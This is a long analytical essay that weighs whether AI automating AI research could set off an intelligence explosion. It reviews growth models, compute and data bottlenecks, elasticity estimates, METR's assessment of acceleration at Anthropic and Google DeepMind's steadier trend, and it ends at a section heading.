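Whether progress looks linear or exponential also depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have gained Elo points at a roughly steady rate, which looks like linear progress. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, on which the ratio between two players gives the odds of one beating the other. On that measure, the same programs have improved exponentially. Both scales are valid, so claims that AI progress is "exponential" or "super-exponential" mean little without a reason for using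 a particular scale.

Singular growth is less sensitive to the choice of scale. If a quantity goes to infinity by some date, its logarithm does too, on the same date. The exception is when one of the measures has a maximum. For example, engineers often describe reliability by the average time between failures. As a system goes from failing once in 100 tasks to once in 1,000 and then to never, that time goes to infinity, but the success rate only rises from 99 percent to 99.9 and then to 100. Physicists call this a coordinate singularity, an infinity that comes from how we measure something and not from the thing itself.

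One of the most widely used measures of AI progress has this property. The METR time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. It has been growing exponentially or perhaps faster. An infinite time horizon would mean that a system could do the kinds of computer task in METR's test at any length and with perfect reliability. The system might still be unable to learn on the job, need far more examples than a person does, or lack creativity. (Nor could the current test show an infinite horizon, since its longest tasks take people 16 hours.)

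A few months of data can't show which kind of growth is under way, even on a good measure. Suppose a score grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. If the pattern continued, the score would rise about 300-fold in the first year but still be finite on every later date. Whether growth is singular depends on the whole future path, because slow progress at one stage can give way to faster progress later. Ord still counts a measured acceleration as some evidence for an explosion, but not proof.

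### The ceilings

Improvement must stop somewhere because reasoning has limits. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, could not predict a chaotic system far ahead, and might lose a game if its opponent started with a large advantage.

Physical resources set another limit. The Sun is one of roughly 200 billion stars in the galaxy, and reaching the others would be slow. Sandberg points out that even at the speed of light, the volume of space within reach grows only with the cube of time, so growth that depends on new matter and energy can't stay exponential forever. Physics also limits how much information an object can hold, but the limit is so high that it rules out little except infinite capacity. An object with a mass of one kilogram and a size of one metre could hold up to around 10^43 bits.

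A real explosion would probably stop well below those limits. The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best possible computer, and the best neural network may make poor use of the chips it runs on. Training data could run short, because a lot of what people know about their work never gets written down. The first AI systems to take over the research might also have a weakness they couldn't fix.

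A software-driven explosion is limited to what the best algorithms could do with existing chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* also describes explosions in which AI systems improve chip designs as well as software, and others in which they improve chip production too. Progress that had stalled in software might therefore resume through a slower feedback loop.

Because the ceilings differ so much, an intelligence explosion would not necessarily end in something close to omniscience. Two explosions that began with different algorithms or different data might end at different levels.

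### From human speed to a plateau

Ord thinks a minimum loop time and a ceiling could give an explosion a recognisable shape. At first, AI would improve exponentially at the pace of human researchers. As AI took over more of the work, the loop would get shorter and growth would speed up. Once the loop was as short as it could get, growth would be exponential again, but much faster. Later, the improvements would start to run out and the curve would flatten.

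Suppose, as a made-up example, that every trip round the loop doubles A, that the first takes a year, and that each takes 20 percent less time than the one before. If trips can keep getting shorter without limit, A becomes infinite after five years. If a trip can't take less than a month, the loop reaches that minimum after about 56 months, when A has grown 4,096-fold. At five years, A is about 65,000 times its starting level. After that, it grows 4,096-fold every year until it nears a ceiling.

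The fast exponential depends on each trip around the loop multiplying A by the same factor. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* shows that with a fixed delay and an r above 1, growth keeps accelerating, so a minimum loop time might not stop the acceleration. Only a ceiling or a fall in r would then end it. If the gains per trip shrink instead, the fast period might be short or never come.

The argument about loop times offers some reassurance that AI won't become infinitely capable on a particular date, but much less about the years before that date. In the made-up example, the minimum loop time still allows a 65,000-fold improvement instead of an infinite one. In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026), Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, stressing the word "probably".

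AI progress could be dangerously fast even if it did not keep accelerating. If automation made it ten times as fast and it then stayed at that speed, each year would bring a decade's worth of advances. Ord thinks many of the dangers of an explosion would already be present, because safety research and society's ability to respond might not speed up to match. Solomonoff raised a similar concern in 1985. He thought that even without the infinity, the scientific community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in about 11 years once machines had matched it. He compared the effect to a single year in which people had to absorb relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, space travel, nuclear weapons, lasers and the digital computer.

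## What could hold it back?

The growth equation for fully automated research has one input, research labour, and better software supplies more of it. Real research also needs chips, data and time, and it needs people until AI can do every part of the job. A shortage of any of these could prevent an explosion even if r is above 1.

### Compute

AI researchers find out whether an idea works mostly by training a model with it, which takes chips. If a company had a hundred times as many researchers but the same number of chips, it could think of far more experiments than it could run. The extra researchers could still help by designing experiments more carefully, dropping the weak ones, and learning from small tests what their predecessors learned from big ones. It is unclear how far this could make up for the lack of chips.

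If the pace of progress equals labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, multiplying the workforce by 100 without adding compute makes progress 100^0.55, or about 12.6, times as fast. If research instead needs labour and compute in fixed proportions, as a haulage firm needs drivers and lorries, the extra researchers have no compute to work with and progress doesn't speed up.

Economists describe such cases with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is 0 for fixed proportions and 1 for the formula above. The table gives the speed-up from a larger workforce on fixed compute, with the weights kept at 55 and 45 percent.

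| Elasticity of substitution | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 158 |
| 2 | 35 | 3,075 |

If the elasticity of substitution between the research inputs is below 1, the inputs are complements, and the speed-up has a limit however many researchers are added. There is no such limit when the elasticity is above 1, because the inputs are then substitutes.

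*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out what this means for a software-driven explosion. If labour and compute are substitutes, an explosion requires r to exceed 1, the familiar condition. At an elasticity of exactly 1, r has to exceed 1 divided by labour's weight. With the weights used here, that threshold is about 1.8, near the top of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. If the inputs are complements, ideas must get so much easier to find as software improves that even a fixed team of human researchers would make progress at an accelerating rate. Whitfill and Wu find that "fairly implausible", and nothing in the record of research suggests it.

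They then tried to estimate the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. Wages rose relative to the price of compute over this period, and the method measures how much the companies increased compute per employee in response. The estimate is 2.58, which means compute per employee rises about sixfold when wages double relative to the price of compute. On this evidence, compute and labour are strong substitutes.

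But the largest models also grew enormously during those years, and a test that was informative for a small model may not be for a large one. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version that replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. They estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that the inputs have to be used in fixed proportions.

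The estimates conflict because compute was getting cheaper relative to wages, while experiments near the size of the largest models were getting more expensive relative to wages. The companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute rather than staff. Buyers who spend a larger share on something as it gets cheaper are substituting towards it, so the version that uses the price of compute suggests that compute and staff are substitutes. The version that uses the price of a large experiment suggests they are complements, because buyers who spend a larger share on something as its price rises usually can't do without it.

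Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute at every company, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently.

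Whether compute would hold back an intelligence explosion depends on how much small experiments reveal about large models. If a test at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-size one, the same chips can run a thousand experiments instead of one. Whitfill and Wu treat this ratio as fixed, but Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and that more research could plausibly improve the extrapolation. Automated researchers that kept getting better at this would loosen the compute limit on their own work. This is the best reply to the compute objection, though it is so far a possibility rather than a measured trend.

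Cunningham and colleagues suggest a simple survey of research managers, asking how much faster they would progress with double the staff, double the compute, or double both. If doubling the staff alone would barely speed up their work, the pessimistic version is probably closer to the truth.

### Tasks that AI can't do

Until automation is complete, the work people still do limits the pace. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and 20 of them go to work that AI can't speed up. If AI does the rest ten times as fast, the project takes 28 days, a speedup of about 3.6 times. Even if AI does the rest instantly, the project still takes 20 days, so the speedup is at most fivefold.

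The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built a general version of this argument for whole economies. In their model, production needs many different tasks, machines take over a growing share of them, and doing a lot of one task doesn't make up for doing too little of another. The slow tasks then come to dominate, which economists call a Baumol effect. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies the model to AI research, with compute in place of machines.

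The fivefold limit is the harshest case, in which research needs every task in fixed proportions. Tadepalli uses an elasticity of 0.61 between tasks, so that doing more of one can partly compensate for doing less of another. People can also move to the tasks that AI can't do. The formula then gives a maximum speed-up of about 62-fold if a fifth of tasks are left to people, and about 370-fold if a tenth are.

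An explosion can happen even if the share of tasks that only people can do never reaches zero, provided that share shrinks fast enough to keep raising the limit it puts on the speed of research. But AI systems must also become more efficient, so that the same chips can do more research work. The remaining human tasks limit progress if only efficiency improves, and if AI only takes on more tasks, the company has to spread the same supply of AI labour over all of them. The slower of these two improvements determines the overall pace, and an explosion needs the returns on both to exceed 1.

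From recent data, Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 on widening the range of tasks (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 on efficiency (0.45 to 2.52), so either return could be too low for an explosion. An explosion occurs in 49 percent of the simulations. Efficiency has the lower return in 80 percent of them, which suggests that low returns on efficiency are more likely to stop the process than tasks that resist automation.

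That conclusion depends on how Tadepalli measures automation. The calculation uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled every four to seven months, and data on how long research tasks take people. As the horizon lengthens, fewer tasks lie beyond it. This method works if a task's length determines how hard it is to automate. But choosing a research direction might take only an afternoon and still be among the last tasks a company hands over to AI. Chan and colleagues say there is no empirical data on which tasks will remain difficult or how strongly they would constrain progress. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so the 49 percent applies to a narrower question than whether an explosion will happen.

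AI may also speed up some parts of model development much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls. If running a model involves two steps that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them, then even reducing that step's compute to zero would only double overall efficiency. Some components also have limited room for improvement. If the code that controls the chips already achieves half of their maximum performance, better code can at most double it. A company in a growth spurt could easily mistake it for the start of an intelligence explosion.

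Davidson and the economists Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek replied in 2026 by considering feedback across several fields at once. Better AI can improve chips as well as software, and it can earn money to buy more compute and data, which improve AI further. According to Chan and colleagues, the four found that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could in principle set off an explosion even if some tasks resist automation. Cunningham and colleagues use the same framework to add up the strengths of the loops, where a total above 1 means self-sustaining acceleration. A software loop with a strength of 0.6, for example, would fade out on its own, but economic loops with a combined strength of 0.5 would raise the total to 1.1.

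The reply is mathematically sound, but it addresses a somewhat different scenario because it drops the assumption of fixed compute that made the software-driven version so fast. The economic loops depend on construction, which requires local consent. Cunningham and colleagues report that opposition caused at least 20 American data centre projects to be cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

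### Time and order

Extra researchers can't speed up an experiment that is already running, and some experiments can't begin until others have finished. Suppose a line of research takes ten steps, each with three days of thinking followed by a two-day experiment. A person would finish in 50 days. An AI system that thinks ten times as fast would finish in 23, only slightly more than twice as fast. A thousand copies could pursue a thousand such lines at once, but each line would still take 23 days.

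Training runs are the longest of these waits. In Ord's analysis, the time each loop takes determines whether growth could ever become infinite, but a three-month run would slow progress well before that mattered. Chan and colleagues mention two ways around this delay. Developers can improve the same model repeatedly after its main training, or use more efficient methods to reach the same level of ability in a shorter run. Both have drawbacks. A company that doubles its training efficiency can produce the same model in half the time or a better model in the same time, but it can't get the full benefit of both. Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much these delays would matter.

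How much researchers can do in parallel is equally uncertain. Trammell's variant of the growth model represents this problem by capping what extra researchers can achieve at once. In *AgentRxiv* (2025), three automated laboratories working in parallel produced 40 papers each and reached given levels of performance sooner than one laboratory working alone. But they cost about $280 in total, against $92 for the single laboratory, and some of that money went on duplicated work, as the stepping-on-toes effect predicts. Three laboratories with a few hundred dollars may be a poor guide to a million researchers, though, and better coordination might avoid much of the waste.

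### Data and checkable results

Developers have trained AI mainly on internet text and expert demonstrations. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. Experts may also struggle to demonstrate tasks that AI already does better than they do.

In mathematics and programming, developers have found another source of training material. A model attempts a problem many times, a computer checks which attempts succeeded, and the model learns from the results. The supply then depends more on compute than on people. AI research suits this method fairly well, because an AI agent can change some code, run it and measure whether training got faster. Biology suits it much less, since the answer may have to come from a slow, costly or noisy laboratory experiment.

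A shortage of data might not stop AI from getting better at AI research, but it could stop the gains from spreading to other tasks. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the economy. Algorithmic progress can keep accelerating if only the narrow abilities feed back into AI research. Broad abilities might lag far behind if they depend on data that better algorithms can't replace. But they might also catch up suddenly, because an automated researcher that is good only at improving benchmark scores could still discover a method that learns from very few examples, which would help with almost every task.

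The dispute over data also concerns who can supply it. Cunningham and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress is progress in data. If that is right, better algorithms alone might achieve little. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel accepts much of the premise but draws the opposite conclusion. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he describes a study that compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Data explained more of the improvement in the main phase of training than design did. But the data had improved mainly because machine-learning researchers found better ways to filter text and to generate it artificially. That work needs no expertise in any other field, so automated researchers could take it over. The finding is less informative about material that only working surgeons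 or engineers could provide. Cunningham and colleagues also think that filtering, at least, brings a one-time gain.

### A threshold for the whole loop

Instead of studying each brake separately, one can ask how much a better AI system currently adds to research, with all the brakes in place. Cunningham and colleagues do this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in staff, compute or other outside inputs. It occurs when

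return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points per unit of efficiency > 1

They set r, the return to research, at their estimate of 1. The last factor is about 6.5, meaning a model gains roughly 6.5 points when its training becomes 2.7 times as efficient. The middle factor must then be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point has to make AI research about 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15 percent more productive.

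The actual figure appears to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that using AI helped engineers. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI makes them four times as productive. Even if that estimate were right, the gain would be a factor of 4^(1/16) per point, or about 9 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think the estimate is very likely too high. They also note that AI tends to help research as a whole less than it helps the people doing it, because labour is only one input.

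They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger. The claim that it is not yet self-sustaining is fragile, because the 9 percent is an average over more than a year of models. If the first eight points had brought no benefit and the last eight all of it, the recent figure would be 19 percent, above the threshold. The threshold also depends on how fast software is improving, and Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. At tenfold, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7 percent, so even the average would exceed it. At 2.5-fold, the threshold rises to about 18 percent. Tadepalli's simulations are sensitive to the same rate. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

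### The sceptics and a reply

The technology writer Ramez Naam takes a more pessimistic view of the same model. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), he estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures of 9 and 15 percent imply a gap of less than twofold. If their other values are right, Naam's estimate would mean that the 16 points between the two Claude models raised research output by 30 to 60 percent, not fourfold. That is not absurd, because a researcher's output depends on much besides writing code.

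Noah Smith, the economics blogger who published Naam's essay, summarises the rest of the case in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026): AI can automate only short stretches of the research process, each gain in ability should add less to the pace of research than the last, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and compute. Naam also saw no acceleration in the data. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas support the point about resources, having found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the one before. But rising costs alone don't rule out an explosion, because costs were also rising in the chip example, where r was nearly 5. Naam's claim that nothing had accelerated now looks weaker, because METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic found an acceleration and attributed most of it to AI.

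Naam still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more general objection. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) disputes the claim that self-improving systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person, and argues that its defenders have not adequately supported the growth it assumes. This is a fair criticism of the older philosophical arguments. Researchers have recently tried to supply the missing support by estimating r, but their estimates range so widely that they only partly answer Thorstad's objection.

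François Chollet has argued since 2017 that self-improving systems already exist and don't explode. In science, his main example, discoveries give scientists better tools and resources have grown exponentially, yet he sees progress as roughly linear because new bottlenecks keep appearing. He also doubts that a mind can become much more intelligent by redesigning itself, since what it can do depends on its surroundings and on the knowledge a whole civilisation has built up. That dependence is a good reason to expect bottlenecks outside the software. The comparison with science is weaker, because more efficient AI immediately allows a company to run more AI researchers, while a discovery in physics doesn't create more physicists.

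Patel finds a more encouraging precedent in mathematics. In 2023, AI models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) attributes this progress to persistence, thousands of rounds of practice on checkable problems, and an ability to connect ideas from different fields. Ord has objected that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful new questions in mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved the prize problem without being able to ask such questions, and that AI research needs this ability even less. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, but AI companies mostly want a training recipe that works, whether or not anyone knows why. Trying thousands of possible recipes would therefore help these companies far more than trying random conjectures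 helps mathematicians.

Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, argued that the hard part of AI research is turning a vague goal into a measure that a system can't cheat. Patel thinks good measures already exist. Researchers can test how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it learns an unfamiliar video game, or whether one trained only on writing from before 1700 can work out general relativity. Methods that do well on one measure often prove useful elsewhere. The transformer, for example, began as a way to improve machine translation. Patel concedes that today's systems are still narrow, and says GPT-6 can't do his video editing. But he expects automated research to produce as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

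This is a good answer to the worry about whether computers can check AI research, but a weaker one to the worry about compute. Checking a finished proof takes almost no compute, while checking a new training recipe means training a model, perhaps a very large one. If small models reliably show what will work in large ones, AI research may well follow mathematics. Otherwise, automated researchers could have a clear measure of success and still spend most of their time waiting for chips.

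## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Until late 2026, outsiders had to judge whether AI was speeding up AI research mostly from company statements and from how much faster people thought they were working. The most direct evidence now comes from eleven weeks that METR staff spent at Anthropic. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. But most of the evidence that persuaded them is secret, and Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up a month earlier.

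### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. From 12 August to 29 October, a team equal to about two and a half full-time people held around fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models itself.

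The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the recent rate, one year brings nearly as much progress as two years did before.

That interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it covers only the error in each model's score, not the uncertainty from choosing which models to include. When METR tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed, the estimates ranged from 1.1, which would be hard to notice from outside, to 2.9, which would mean almost three years of progress in one year. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

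The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier figures may be understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic also had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which makes the later rise look steeper. And as its models approach full marks on more of the tests, the index measures further progress less precisely.

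Newer, unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change in the rate of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no other change in the rate. The unreleased models also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

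METR based its overall judgment on more than the index. Most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It is uncertain how far the gains extend to less well-specified work.

A doubling in the rate of progress is well short of an intelligence explosion, which would require progress to keep accelerating. Progress may instead continue at the doubled rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers can't check this, because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version.

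### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures of model development, and details of forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and mark where they depended on redacted evidence. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

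Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a description of what had sped up its research could help a competitor. But the public is left with a benchmark analysis that has a wide range of results, and METR's assurance that the rest of the evidence supports the middle of that range. METR itself thinks readers have to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

There are some reasons to trust that judgment. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of Claude, mostly for data analysis. It disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. But METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions, and disclosing that pressure does not remove it.

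The access did reveal that Anthropic's public and private accounts differed. In August, the company publicly put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. From numbers in that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

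### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

A company can improve its models faster for many reasons, such as hiring more people, buying more chips, or discovering a training method that happens to work very well. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, "perhaps" 80 percent.

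The 80 percent is a subjective estimate. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that researchers used to skip some experiments because coding each idea took a day or two, and that with AI they now try far more of them.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert METR's two central estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, and brought their forecasts forward as a result. The figure is close to 2^0.8 (1.74), or 80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. Both of METR's estimates are uncertain, so the speed-up could easily be much lower or higher.

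#### A late arrival of reasoning training

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards), proposes an explanation that doesn't require AI to have sped up research. The industry's best scores began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which they train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. That change came almost entirely from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores showed no such change in 2024, but their rate of improvement suddenly doubled in late 2025, with roughly steady progress before and after.

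Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. Anthropic's acceleration might therefore mean only that it got large-scale reasoning training to work a year later than OpenAI did. Each company seems to have doubled its pace once. If AI assistance had added a new acceleration to the old one, we might expect the industry's fastest pace to have doubled twice, which it has not.

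This account fits the public data well. It could also explain part of the drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes other developers, because the earlier data then include OpenAI's faster period. It agrees with METR's view that non-AI factors mattered in late 2025. The disagreement is about what has kept progress fast since then. METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted, so outsiders can't judge how well they address nostalgebraist's argument. Future scores should help, because a late switch to reasoning training would change the slope once, while growing help from AI would keep raising it.

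#### The growth of research compute

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) raises a different objection. It accepts that AI has made researchers more productive, but argues that a sensible company would respond by giving them more compute. If researchers can produce ideas twice as fast, chips for testing those ideas become more valuable, so the company should move chips to research or buy more. Part of the resulting progress then comes from the extra chips.

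Tadepalli uses the labour^0.55 × compute^0.45 formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. If AI multiplies research labour by the same factor as the company multiplies its research compute, labour accounts for 55 percent of the combined effect and compute for 45 percent. Dividing METR's 80 percent in that ratio attributes 44 percent to AI and 36 percent to compute, leaving 20 percent unexplained. For a twofold acceleration, AI would contribute a factor of about 1.36, research compute about 1.28 and everything else about 1.15.

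METR's statement about training compute does not settle this, because the chips that train a finished model are separate from those that test ideas. METR also did not foresee a significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months. Tadepalli accepts that, but attributes it to Anthropic's ability to keep adding research compute. One researcher told METR that code was no longer a bottleneck, and that only ideas and compute were.

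The calculation assumes that the cost per chip stays the same however much compute the company adds. That is probably false, as Tadepalli admits, because extra chips have to be bought or taken from training and serving customers. If the cost rises steeply, the company adds less compute and AI's share of the credit is larger. But for that share to get back to 80 percent, the cost of additional compute would have to rise about 2.5-fold each time the quantity doubled. If labour and compute are complements, AI's share stays below 75 percent even if the cost rises fourfold with each doubling.

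Anthropic might also have been slow to move its chips. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share would reach 80 percent only if the company had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a year, which seems unlikely for a business that depends heavily on allocating compute well. Giving labour more weight in the formula could also raise AI's share, but the weight would have to be around 90 percent. Epoch AI's spending estimates suggest that compute should have the larger weight, since AI companies spend more on research compute than on staff.

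Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from what a rational company would do, which is the weakness of the argument. METR had access to internal compute data, which may have justified its figure. Tadepalli's more charitable explanation is that METR counted the benefit of extra research compute as part of AI's effect, because the company would have had little use for the chips without AI to generate and code the experiments.

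If so, both figures could be right, and which one to use depends on the question. To predict how fast Anthropic will progress while it keeps buying chips, it makes sense to include the compute that AI made worth buying. In a software-driven explosion, though, compute stays roughly constant, so that part of the gain is unavailable. The 44 percent figure is then more relevant, and it implies a much weaker feedback loop than METR's 80 percent.

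### Google DeepMind's steadier trend

By contrast, Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. A new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company credited that to more compute and organisational investment. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it.

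This is the closest we have to a second measurement of the same quantity, and it is a reason not to assume that other companies have sped up as Anthropic has. It also shows that a company can hand over most of its coding to AI without an obvious change in the pace of progress. But the two companies use different indexes, and Google DeepMind assessed itself. Progress could also have stayed steady because AI's help only offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

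Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, sounded more confident a few weeks later. The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. He may have been describing newer work, or using the term broadly to include any help from AI. Either way, the October report deserves more weight, because a measured trend is stronger evidence than an interview remark without a figure.

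### More code, more output and faster progress

Anthropic has published a much larger number than any of these. *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Even an accurate productivity figure would not show how much faster AI was improving.

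Suppose a researcher used to spend half the week coding and the other half reading, planning experiments and interpreting results. With AI, the researcher produces eight times as much code but does no more of the other work. Research needs both, so useful output rises less than eightfold. In the simplest economic formula, AI multiplies the researcher's useful output by 8^0.5, or about 2.83. This factor is called the uplift. Testing the extra ideas still takes chips, and if the supply of chips is unchanged, Greenblatt's formula gives a pace of research about 1.8 times the old one (2.83^0.55).

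The example follows an analysis by Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, of what an eightfold rise in code implied about uplift at Anthropic. The simple formula may misjudge how well code can replace other kinds of research work, so Kwa recalculated the uplift for different elasticities of substitution, assuming that researchers divide their time in the most productive way.

| Elasticity between code and other work | Coding speed per hour | Share of time spent coding with AI | Uplift |
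|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes with how well code substitutes for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers shift their time to other work, so code could rise eightfold only if AI had made coding extremely fast. If it is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time coding, and a smaller speedup is enough. The data also rule out fixed proportions, because a researcher who needed exactly as much code as other work could at most double both, however fast coding became.

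Kwa's result is much more sensitive to the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa assumes half, roughly the median of what colleagues considered reasonable, but is quite unsure of it. The same formula gives an uplift of 1.9 if the share is 30 percent and 4.3 if it is 70 percent.

The eightfold figure might also overstate the increase, because AI often takes more lines of code to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, a rough central estimate, the real increase is about 4.4-fold. With that increase, a version of Kwa's model in which AI helps less with important code gives an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1.

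Some of the code may have little value. Kwa describes colleagues at METR using AI to build a diagram of a project's dependencies, or to redo all of a project's statistics for a single check. People may also spend more time coding because it has become more fun. If half of all new code at Anthropic were worthless and the rest were one and a half times as long as necessary, the eightfold increase would shrink to about 2.7-fold, and the uplift to about 1.6.

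Kwa still thinks the uplift from coding agents alone was probably above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. Code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and then 8 times. Wordier AI code is unlikely to explain that whole rise, because AI already wrote most of the code at the start of it. The calculation also leaves out any gains from AI in other work. If AI made that work 1.3 times as productive, an uplift of 2.8 would become 3.2. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion, and one company's line count seems to be weak evidence for it. The analysis is more convincing as evidence that the uplift must be much smaller than 8.

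#### Working backwards from a doubling

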